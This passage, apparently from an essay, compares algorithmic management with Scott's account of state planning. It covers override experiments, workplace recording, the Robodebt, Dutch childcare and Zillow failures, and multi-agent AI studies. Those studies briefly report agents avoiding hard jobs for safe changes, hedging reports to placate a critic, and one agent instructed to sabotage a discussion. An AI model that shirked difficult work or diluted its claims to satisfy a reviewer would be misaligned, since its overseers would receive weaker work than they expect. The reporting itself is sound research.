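Ferreira and Cermeño León take this as evidence that managers had tacit knowledge the software lacked, such as who wrote well or stayed reliable under pressure. But the agency recorded its analysts' years of experience, which a better algorithm could have used. The lists were also filled in June, before 34 of the analysts had been hired. The experiment may also overstate how well the managers did, because they had fewer analysts than usual to consider. It shows that a crude rule can do worse than a competent manager.

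The experiment also used the same software more gently, by showing a suggested completion date on the analyst's list for a random selection of cases. These cases were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time, mainly when a manager had assigned them.

In another experiment, reported in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a limit on overrides. They studied a Chinese vending-machine company with more than 59,000 machines, where software recommends how many of each product workers should restock. They randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. The first had to follow the software, the second could override it freely, and the third could reduce the recommended quantity for at most two products per machine.

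Workers who could override the algorithm freely cut stock by 1.95 per cent, but sales also fell by 1.19 per cent. Workers with limited overrides cut stock by 1.28 per cent without reducing sales, and Zhao and colleagues found that these workers were better at choosing which products to override.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the limit could help. Suppose a worker wants to cut five products on a machine, and the cuts would be worth +4, +2, −1, −3 and −4 to the company. If the worker makes all five cuts, the company loses 2. If the worker can make only two and knows which are best, the company gains 6. If the worker picks two at random, the company loses 0.8 on average. A limit therefore reduces the loss even if workers choose at random, but it produces a gain only if they can tell their good ideas from their weak ones. The vending-machine workers apparently could, at least in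 part, and the experienced ones gained most.

### Information, habit and feedback

These results suggest that overrides help when a person has information the model lacks and hurt when they reflect taste or habit. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, fits this explanation. Managers there improved on the software's forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain, but made the forecasts worse when others pressured them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

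The rule risks being true by definition, because researchers can rarely see why someone overrode the software and are tempted to attribute successful overrides to information and failed ones to habit. A fair test has to identify in advance where people should know more than the software. The stage of a product's life works well for this, because anyone can look up how long a product has been on sale and how fast its sales are growing. In the car-parts experiment, merchants beat the software on growing products. In the vending-machine experiment, which took place in a different country and trade, the gains from limited overrides were also largest for growing products. If this explanation is right, people's advantage on each product is temporary, because the software catches up as sales data accumulate, but they regain an advantage when a new product arrives.

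The results for recruiters and judges are harder to explain. A recruiter has read the CV and often conducted an interview, and a judge has seen the defendant in court. Both have information that the software lacks, yet most of them did worse when they relied on that information. They may have given it too much weight, and they had little chance to find out. The recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' data were unlikely to manage the people they hired, and a judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial. The team leaders in Peru, by contrast, dealt with their analysts daily and had some idea of how well each one worked. Scott's examples of metis, such as steering a boat, involve quick, clear feedback, and his argument may apply much less to jobs without it.

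Feedback isn't always enough, though. Zalando's managers could see their sales, but an average product category contains about 39,000 products, and nobody can think carefully about the price of each one in every country where the company sells. The managers coped by applying uniform discounts. Much of what looks like bad judgement in these experiments may be due to a lack of time.

Workers with good information may also decide not to use it. BlueSky Thinking describes an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam in which people penalised workers for disregarding an AI's recommendation even when the worker's own decision turned out better. A worker who expects this will override the software only when very sure, or not at all. An employer could then see few overrides and wrongly conclude that its staff have nothing to add.

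### Learning from the best drivers and call-centre workers

If people's advantage is information, a firm may try to collect it and give it to the software. Amazon tried this in 2021 in a public competition with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Route-planning software normally looks for the shortest or quickest order to visit a set of addresses, but drivers often choose a different order because they know where they can park and which street is blocked in the morning. Amazon gave contestants several thousand past routes, each rated for quality, and scored entries by how closely they matched the order drivers had followed on other good routes.

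The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, noticed that drivers usually finished one small delivery zone before entering the next, and that they visited the zones in a regular order. They added these habits as constraints to a conventional route-planning program. Much of the drivers' practice could therefore be stated as rules, which made it techne in Scott's terms.

But Amazon had drawn the zones itself, and the drivers may partly have been following its suggested order. In that case, the winners recovered some of the company's planning along with the drivers' knowledge. The scoring also rewarded imitation, so an entry that found a better route than the driver's would have lost points. The competition could therefore show that software can copy good drivers, but not that it can improve on them.

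The call-centre study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond goes further because it measured results. The least skilled and experienced workers solved about 30 per cent more problems per hour with the AI assistant, twice the average gain. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. Workers also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it unexpectedly stopped working, those who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived.

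The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to handle the common ones, and the assistant had too few examples of the very rare ones to help much. This is roughly what we would expect if the assistant were spreading know-how that already existed in the company.

Experience mattered more in a later experiment. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised trial with nearly 6,000 shoppers for Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, in about 160 shops. Some received AI guidance on where to walk and where to find each product. The guidance improved productivity and service, but who benefited most depended heavily on experience.

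The two results may differ because the call-centre assistant gave novices an expert's answers, while the Instacart guidance gave shoppers directions. A shopper who has found the right shelf still has to choose the fruit and suggest substitutes for missing items.

### Recording people at work

Taylor thought managers should gather their workers' knowledge, and in 2026 some employers did so with screen recorders and head cameras. In April, Meta told its American staff that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasional snapshots of their screens. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that the company wanted the data to build AI agents that could do office work on their own. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews, but it was also planning to lay off 10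 per cent of its workforce worldwide. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quoted a memo in which the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, expected agents to "primarily do the work" while staff directed them and checked the results.

The skills Meta said it was after were modest. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), an internal announcement gave choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts as examples. Little would be lost if machines took over that knowledge. But the same recordings would also show how people handle an awkward case or work around a faulty program, which is much closer to metis.

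Staff could not opt out at first. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that Meta let them pause the recording for half an hour at a time after more than 1,500 of them signed a petition. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that the company paused the whole programme later in June because it had left sensitive data exposed. An engineer had found that people across the company could open the recordings, including private conversations. By September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said that taking part would be optional if it resumed. The company has not said whether it used any of the data to train a model, so the case confirms only that a large employer recorded its staff for this purpose.

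The petition had won a half-hour pause, but the recording stopped only after a leak. Factory workers in India had even less influence. *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (DW, 2026) reports that thousands of them wear cameras that film their movements, and that AI companies buy the footage to train robots for factories and warehouses. GoodElectronics, summarising a Guardian investigation, writes that the factories were paid but that many workers did not fully understand what the recordings were for.

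At a garment factory outside Delhi, human resources staff told tailors that the cameras on their heads would let clients see the quality of the work, which would bring more orders and higher pay. The tailors suspected another reason, and The Wire reports that they prised the cameras open, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and voices.

A head camera captures much of a tailor's skill by recording where the hands go, but it doesn't record how hard the cloth pulls against them. The tailors' suspicion may also lead them to hold back, as Taylor's machinists did, which would spoil the data.

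### When the experts have left

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory predicts that a firm will give its workers less say once it owns a system that can do much of their work. The firm may also employ fewer of them. The cases here don't cover any firm after the workers it had recorded were gone, so they don't show what happens next.

The risk depends on how fast the work changes. Suppose a fifth of the problems a call centre handles are replaced by new kinds each year because the company keeps updating its products. An assistant that learns nothing new would have examples for 80 per cent of the problems after one year, 64 per cent after two and 51 per cent after three. If only 2 per cent were replaced each year, it would still have examples for 94 per cent after three years, and the firm might not notice any decline.

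A firm doesn't need its whole workforce to prevent this. Somebody has to solve each new problem, but the system can then pass the solution on to everyone else, so a few dozen experts might be enough for a centre that once employed a thousand people. The software could also find some solutions itself by trying things out on a test copy of the product. Replacing these experts would be harder, because the call-centre workers with the best answers had learned by handling ordinary calls, which are the first that a firm would hand over to an AI agent.

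Managers may find this hard to see in their accounts, because in the first year after the experts leave, the firm saves their wages and still has nearly all of their knowledge. The owners of the first spruce crop similarly profited from soil they were not replenishing. The comparison is limited, though, because a firm can test its system on new problems every month and hire people again when the results get worse, whereas a forester had to wait decades for the same warning.

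### Consulting workers before the software arrives

An override corrects one decision by the software. Workers can also influence the rule itself, as the teams at the NUMMI car plant did when they wrote their own standards. Milanez tested a form of this for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated algorithmic management system. Researchers could alter the simulation in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works councils, which represent employees, then discussed how the system should operate.

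The participants agreed on a design that they judged would improve the workers' jobs and preserve the productivity gains the firm wanted from the software. Their view of productivity was an opinion based on a simulation, and people who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it. The finding would be stronger if a firm had installed the agreed system in one workshop and the original in another, then compared output and injuries after a year.

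Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people and in other industries and countries. The country could matter a great deal, because German law gives works councils a say over technology that can monitor employees, so the managers in these firms would have needed an agreement in any case. An American warehouse manager can consult staff and still install the original design.

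## Inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

Override experiments measure thousands of ordinary decisions, few of which cause lasting harm. Official inquiries examine schemes that have already failed, and investigators use legal powers to obtain documents and question the people who ran them. Australia and the Netherlands have held inquiries into partly automated welfare systems that harmed many of the people who depended on them. The American property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business in 2021, is a useful commercial comparison, although no public inquiry examined it.

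### A year's income divided by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The scheme took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period, and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight.

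Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. She reports all of this correctly, and her employer correctly reports $26,000 for the year. The system averages that to $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefit. If the benefit is $600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the system calculates that she should have received only $175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing, and the 10 per cent penalty that the department usually added brings the demand to about $6,078.

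The average is also $1,000 too low for the months when she was working, but that error does not help her because she received no benefit then. The calculation would have been correct if her employer had stated that she worked only half the year, but employers often gave the whole year as the period of employment.

An annual total is an adequate simplification for income tax, which people pay by the year, but not for a benefit that depends on income each fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the official inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

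The department had matched the same records for years without a scandal. Each year, officials picked about 20,000 files with the largest and most suspicious differences, checked each one, and asked the person or the employer about it. Under Robodebt, the department treated the mismatch itself as evidence of a debt, which people then had to disprove. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week.

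barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the 2023 report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A royal commission is Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. The Commission found that officials had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. The letters asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although the department's website advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some people confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

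### Five years of warnings

Lawyers and officials in another department, Social Services, saw the problem before the scheme began, but their advice and most later advice went unheeded.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaging may not fit the law | The proposal sent to Cabinet does not mention averaging |
| 2015 | Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots make contact | The department launches the full scheme in 2016 |
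| December 2016 | The main welfare charities' council writes to the minister about false debts | Ministers defend the scheme in the media |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates | Officials mislead the Ombudsman, who reports that the debts are accurate |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members reject debts based on averaging | The department corrects those cases and carries on |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors draft advice that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises it or acts on it |
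| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages cannot prove a debt | The scheme ends in November |

The pilots were a warning because the department averaged the income of people who did not reply. If 60 per cent did not reply, averaging would decide most cases, and the resulting debts would probably be wrong. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* also includes a whistleblower's account that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already sent in. If so, the department had banned the overrides most likely to help, those based on information the software lacked.

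It had a financial reason to do so. The government expected 866,857 reviews to save $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 each, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the amount saved, so a false debt counted in the scheme's favour. Telling Cabinet about averaging would also have meant asking Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits.

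Legal challenges ended the scheme. The department avoided a ruling in the first Federal Court case by recalculating the woman's debt to zero. But the case had led government lawyers to recommend seeking the Solicitor-General's advice, which made the second case impossible to defend. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of around $4,070 each. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, which it later promised to refund. The judge referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement allows bereaved relatives who became mentally ill as a result to claim compensation.

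The June 2026 settlement provides $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure seems to add the two settlements to the $1.763 billion of cancelled debts, about $1 billion of which the government had never collected. The government therefore lost much less than the figure suggests, although the figure excludes the cost of running the scheme.

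### Blunder or deceit

Official accounts of Robodebt changed as investigators obtained more documents. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved an earlier settlement of $112 million wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

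The Royal Commission then obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. There was so little direct evidence of who had made which decisions that the Commission had to reconstruct events from emails and briefing papers. It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had failed to ask an obvious question and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

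The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the agency's report, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not. The agency did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because their key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

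The Commission's inquiry could trace how a sentence about averaging disappeared between a ministerial briefing in February 2015 and a Cabinet paper in March, which no survey or experiment could have done. But the Commission studied only a scheme that had failed, so its report, like Scott's case histories, cannot show how often data matching goes wrong. The best comparison is with the older method in the same case, which used the same records but had an official check each file.

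### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch scandal involved a more sophisticated model and a harsher rule. The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, and the tax office later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, the office used a self-learning risk model to help choose which applications its staff should examine. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office had used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the model, which was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the office €2.75 million. The office had singled out about 11,000 families with dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

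The model affected whom officials checked, but the repayment rules determined how much a check could cost parents. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000, but they can prove they paid only €1,800 of their share. The allowance covers five-sixths of the cost, so on €11,800 they were entitled to about €9,833. A proportional rule would ask them to repay €167, but the tax office demanded the whole €10,000, about sixty times as much.

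The law explains most of the severity, and the risk scoring helps to explain who suffered. With a proportional rule, the biased model would still have discriminated by sending some families more than their share of small bills, but it would have ruined few of them. With random checks and the harsh rule, the office would still have ruined families, though not the same ones.

Debts grew quickly for people who could not pay. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The same article reports that 3,104 children were removed from affected families, while DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), published in the same month, reports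 "over 1,600". Neither figure shows how many removals the scandal caused. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had raised the risk of child protection measures, though an average can hide families for whom it did.

A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". According to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020), the committee held ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges partly responsible. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won that election and formed another government.

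A second parliamentary inquiry investigated how this could have happened and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice") in 2024. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was “blind to the people”* (2024), the inquiry found that Parliament had passed stricter fraud laws while budget cuts and digitisation left people with less help filling in forms. Officials then punished innocent mistakes as fraud. The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, told the inquiry in 2023 that the government "sees the citizen as a fraudster", according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023).

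Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch rule had court approval for years, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes legality as necessary but not sufficient for legitimate authority, and the Dutch rule is a clear example. An independent auditor who checked only whether the tax office was following the law would have found little wrong with its demands for full repayment.

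Compensation has had the opposite problem. To avoid years of individual assessments, the government promised recognised victims a flat €30,000, with more for larger losses. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a report by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. The ministry had recognised roughly 40,000 by the end of 2024, so the error is very large if the report is right. At €30,000 each, 20,000 payments would come to €600 million.

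A flat payment is also a simplification, and it ignores as much about a family as the repayment rule did, but taxpayers share the cost of its mistakes instead of a few families bearing all of it. Under Australia's settlement, people who repaid money they did not owe can similarly choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss, or apply for an individual assessment and wait longer.

### Zillow's houses

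Zillow runs a website that estimates the value of most American homes. In 2018 it began to use such estimates to buy homes itself, through a business called Zillow Offers, which paid cash, made light repairs and resold them. Its software had to forecast the price at which each house would sell several months later. In the third quarter of 2021 the company bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business, wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been much harder to forecast than the company expected.

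A company that acts on a forecasting model at this scale can lose a lot of money even if the model is good on average. Suppose Zillow owns 10,000 homes worth $300,000 each and its typical error is 5 per cent, or $15,000. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about $1.5 million. If the model overvalues the whole market by 5 per cent, Zillow loses $15,000 on every home, or $150 million in total. Relying on a single forecast creates a monoculture in Scott's sense, because one error can affect every home.

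Sellers made the problem worse because they could refuse offers. A homeowner who knows about a damp basement will accept a high offer quickly, while one with a new kitchen will turn down a low offer. The company therefore buys more of the homes it has overvalued than of those it has undervalued, even if its estimates are right on average. Local knowledge undermined the central model, although the people who had that knowledge profited from it.

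Zillow's managers also chose to grow quickly. After the closure, the business press reported that managers trying to catch up with a rival, Opendoor, had restricted analysts' freedom to question the algorithm's prices. These reports rely largely on unnamed employees, and nobody with the Royal Commission's powers has tested them. If they are right, Zillow, like the organisation that ran Robodebt, set a volume target and then limited the staff who could have caught errors. Opendoor kept buying homes and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, which suggests that Zillow's software was not the only problem.

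### Scott's conditions in a democracy

None of the three cases meets all four of Scott's conditions for disaster.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative ordering | Matched tax and benefit records | Risk scores for applications | A forecast price for each home |
| High-modernist ideology | Little: the aim was savings | Little: the aim was to stop fraud | Some, in its trust in forecasting |
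| Authoritarian state | No, but it could seize tax refunds | No, but it could stop all benefits | No, and sellers could refuse |
| Weak civil society | Strong, but claimants were weak | Strong, but claimants were weak | Strong |

The two welfare schemes seem to be a problem for Scott's theory, because they did serious harm in countries with elections, free newspapers and independent courts. One reply is that the theory concerns catastrophes, and the harm was far smaller than in Tanzania or China. Another is that Scott's last two conditions, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society, can hold locally. An Australian on benefits faced an agency that could take money without a court order, demanded proof the person no longer had, and did not explain its calculation. If so, Scott's theory would apply to any office with enough power over people who cannot challenge it.

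The second reply fits these cases well, but it weakens the theory. Most tax offices, welfare agencies and large employers have that kind of power over somebody, and most do not produce a failure like Robodebt. High-modernist ideology also seems unnecessary. The officials behind Robodebt had a savings target, not a wish to redesign society, and their minister had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop".

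Robodebt also involved a kind of illegibility that Scott says less about. The state could see a claimant's earnings, but neither the claimant nor Cabinet could see the averaging rule. Australia's institutions could have stopped the scheme much earlier if officials had not hidden the rule from them. For this condition, whether a society has courts and an opposition matters less than whether they can see what the software does.

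### What stopped them

Zillow's commercial scheme ended fastest once the problem was known. It had run for three and a half years, but the company stopped buying homes within weeks of realising that it had overpaid. Robodebt ran for five years after the first legal warning and almost three after newspapers had widely reported false debts. In the Netherlands, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, the Council of State changed its reading of the law in 2019, and the government resigned in 2021.

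The main difference between Zillow and Robodebt is who paid for the errors. Zillow's losses appeared in its own accounts, while Robodebt's errors appeared as revenue until 2020, when the government announced refunds after the Solicitor-General had advised that it could not defend the class action's claim to the money. Losses would not have stopped Zillow so quickly if it could have passed them on to the sellers.

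Courts did more to repair harm than the resistance in Scott's cases, but neither courts nor newspapers were obviously faster. Tanzanian villagers began to neglect the communal fields almost at once, and Mao ended the campaign against sparrows after two years, though nobody compensated the families of those who starved. A villager could dodge a bad rule, whereas the class action led to refunds for 381,000 Australians and a court declaration that debts based only on averaging were invalid.

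Individual appeals achieved much less than the class action. If one debtor in a hundred appeals and all of them win, the scheme loses one per cent of its revenue and can carry on. The tribunal's decisions were unpublished, which made it easier for the department to ignore their reasoning and meant that one person's win did not help other debtors. The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included publishing the legally significant social security decisions of the tribunal's successor, opening agencies' algorithms to independent experts, consulting front-line staff about new programmes, and having senior officials spend time in front-line work.

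## Experiments with AI agents that coordinate work

In experiments with AI agents, researchers can give the same task to the same model many times and change only who assigns the work and who checks it. This allows a fairer comparison than an inquiry into a failed organisation, which can study the failure only once, after the damage. Researchers can check the results of most of these tasks, for example by running tests on a repaired program.

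### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does all the work and keeps the whole history in view.
- Independent agents each attempt the task alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- A central agent divides the task, hands out the parts and reviews what comes back.
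- Peers exchange messages over several rounds and settle on an answer together.
- A hybrid team has a central agent, but its other members can also talk to each other.

The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 combinations of these arrangements, up to nine models and six sets of tasks. The members of a team shared a computing budget about equal to that of a single agent. The table shows the change in success rate, compared with a single agent, on five of the sets.

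| Task | Independent agents | Central agent | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On the sixth set, jobs typed at a computer's command line, central coordination cut the success rate by 19 per cent.

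Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent read the news about a merger, another read the company's filings, a third examined the effect on its operations, and the central agent combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft is a short chain of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and made the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work.

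Across all the tasks, central coordination succeeded about as often as a single agent (46.3 per cent against 46.6) but took 28 turns instead of 7. The most reliable pattern was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. In a smaller test on web searches, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, whichever company's models they used. Scott would have expected this result, though it comes from only one kind of task.

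### How errors spread

In the study, independent agents multiplied errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times and centrally coordinated teams 4.4 times. The researchers based these figures on the text the agents produced as they worked, and used them to estimate how much extra work the agents' mistakes caused. The differences in results were far smaller. Independent agents failed 63 per cent of the time, about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, which failed 53 per cent of the time. The estimated spread of errors also did not predict how well a team performed once the researchers had allowed for its other features. Still, the ranking makes sense, because a central agent that reviews the work can catch mistakes that would get through a step that merely joins answers.

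A central plan can also prevent agents from interfering with one another's work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming jobs, some of which depended on others. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the typical team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own jobs, the typical team worked only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent and failed 19 tests instead of 4. Agents overwrote one another's files and started jobs before the prerequisites were ready. But the assigned teams waited longer for their slowest member, because no other agent could take over its job.

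The researchers had designed the jobs and knew exactly how they fitted together. Few head offices understand their work so completely. The result shows that central assignment works well when the planner's knowledge of the work is accurate, which Scott would not dispute.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran about 25,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents. In one arrangement, a central agent gave every other agent a role before any of them started. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw what the earlier ones had finished before it chose its own role or decided that it had nothing to add. The second arrangement produced work of 14 per cent higher quality. The central agent had to guess what each agent would produce, while agents later in the fixed order could see the finished work. Agents that all chose their roles at once, without seeing any current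 work, did worst. The effect of free choice also depended on the model's ability, as it helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly but lowered the quality of a weaker model's work by about 10 per cent.

### A manager who can send work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated the effect of a manager's power to order revisions. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 laptops from their specifications and customer reviews. Each laptop got two reports, from teams that were identical except that one team's manager could order up to two revisions and the other's could only comment.

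Reports from teams whose manager lacked this power scored about a tenth of a point higher for usefulness and clarity on a five-point scale. The manager's power also raised token use by 51.5 per cent. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and customers pay for them. The first drafts were equally good, so the difference came from the revisions, which added many words like "may" and "could". An agent that has to satisfy a critic without any new facts can easily do so by claiming less.

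Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves work the manager can verify and harms work on which it can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because the checkable part of the reports, the laptops' specifications, was already nearly perfect in both kinds of team, leaving the manager almost nothing to improve.

The evidence for a mixture of central and decentralised control, which many researchers now suspect is best, is weaker than it looks. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested fifteen arrangements, from fully central to fully decentralised, and found that a mixture beat both extremes in five settings out of six. But thirteen of the fifteen were mixtures, so if all fifteen were equally good and their results differed only by luck, a mixture would still come top 13 times in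 15, or about five times in six.

### Teams of a thousand

Companies have meanwhile built much larger teams. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin), the company's own account, describes how Cursor first gave the agents equal status and let them claim jobs in a shared file. Twenty agents then worked at the speed of two or three, because most were waiting for the file. Once Cursor fixed that, the agents avoided difficult jobs and made small, safe changes. The company solved most of these problems by dividing the agents into planners, who created jobs, and workers, who did them. Fortune (2026) compared the result to an orchestra. In about a week the agents wrote more than a million lines of code.

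Cursor also tried an agent that checked and combined the other agents' work, but removed it because it delayed them more than it helped. Lin concludes that too little structure makes agents duplicate work and drift, and that "too much structure creates fragility". This is almost Scott's position. However, Cursor had no control group and had a product to sell.

Eight months later Microsoft got large teams of agents to work without planners. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild five large programs in six hours without internet access. Each agent announced the job it was taking, did it, tested it and merged it into the shared version. With one agent, the rebuilt programs passed an average of 19 per cent of tests; with 128 agents, they passed 29 per cent. On pandoc, a document converter, one agent reached 34 per cent, 128 agents 51 per cent and 1,024 agents 55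 per cent.

*Silo-Bench* (March 2026) described coordination among 50 to 100 agents as largely beyond the models of the time. Teams of more than a thousand agents can now work together on one program without a leader, and larger teams get further in the same time. They still fall well short of finishing the hardest programs in six hours.

These gains are consistent with the finding that teams were no better than single agents on average. Kim, Gu and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget among a team's members, while Zhan and colleagues gave each new agent its own budget. The programs were also so hard that a single agent scored well below 45 per cent, the level above which extra agents stop helping.

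Extra agents add overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger teams used more. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), a single agent scored 92 out of 100 and the best team scored 94, with about ten times the coordination overhead. Some jobs cannot be divided among agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an experiment in which sixteen agents stopped making progress because they had all hit the same large bug.

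Microsoft's system also separates two of Scott's conditions that usually come together. It has a great deal of administrative order but no head office. Agents label each entry in a shared record, open to all of them, as, for example, a confirmed fact, a failed attempt or a claim on a job. They could also use the record to object. While rebuilding the programming language PHP, several agents approved a contribution, but after another agent found a case in which it failed, they withdrew their approval until its author had fixed it.

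### When the team ignores its expert

An objection helps only if the other agents give it enough weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one exercise, which psychologists have long used with people, each team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a shipwreck. One agent had the coastguard's reasons for the correct order.

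The teams did worse than their best member even when the researchers told them who it was. On five sets of academic and factual questions, they fell short by 6 to 41 per cent. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. Human teams usually defer to an expert they can identify. One advantage of compromising was that an agent instructed to sabotage the discussion did little harm.

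This result is more troubling for Scott's argument than a bad central plan would be, because it suggests that a team without a hierarchy can contain the knowledge it needs and still lose it. Pappu and colleagues used older models for the shipwreck exercise, but their other teams included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Agents built from the same model can often predict one another, which helps them coordinate. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) describes agents that had to divide up a set of goals and resolve conflicts without discussing them. Copies of one small model chose the same solution 96.6 per cent of the time, and copies of another did so 99.0 per cent of the time. But copies that agree this often will also agree when they are wrong.

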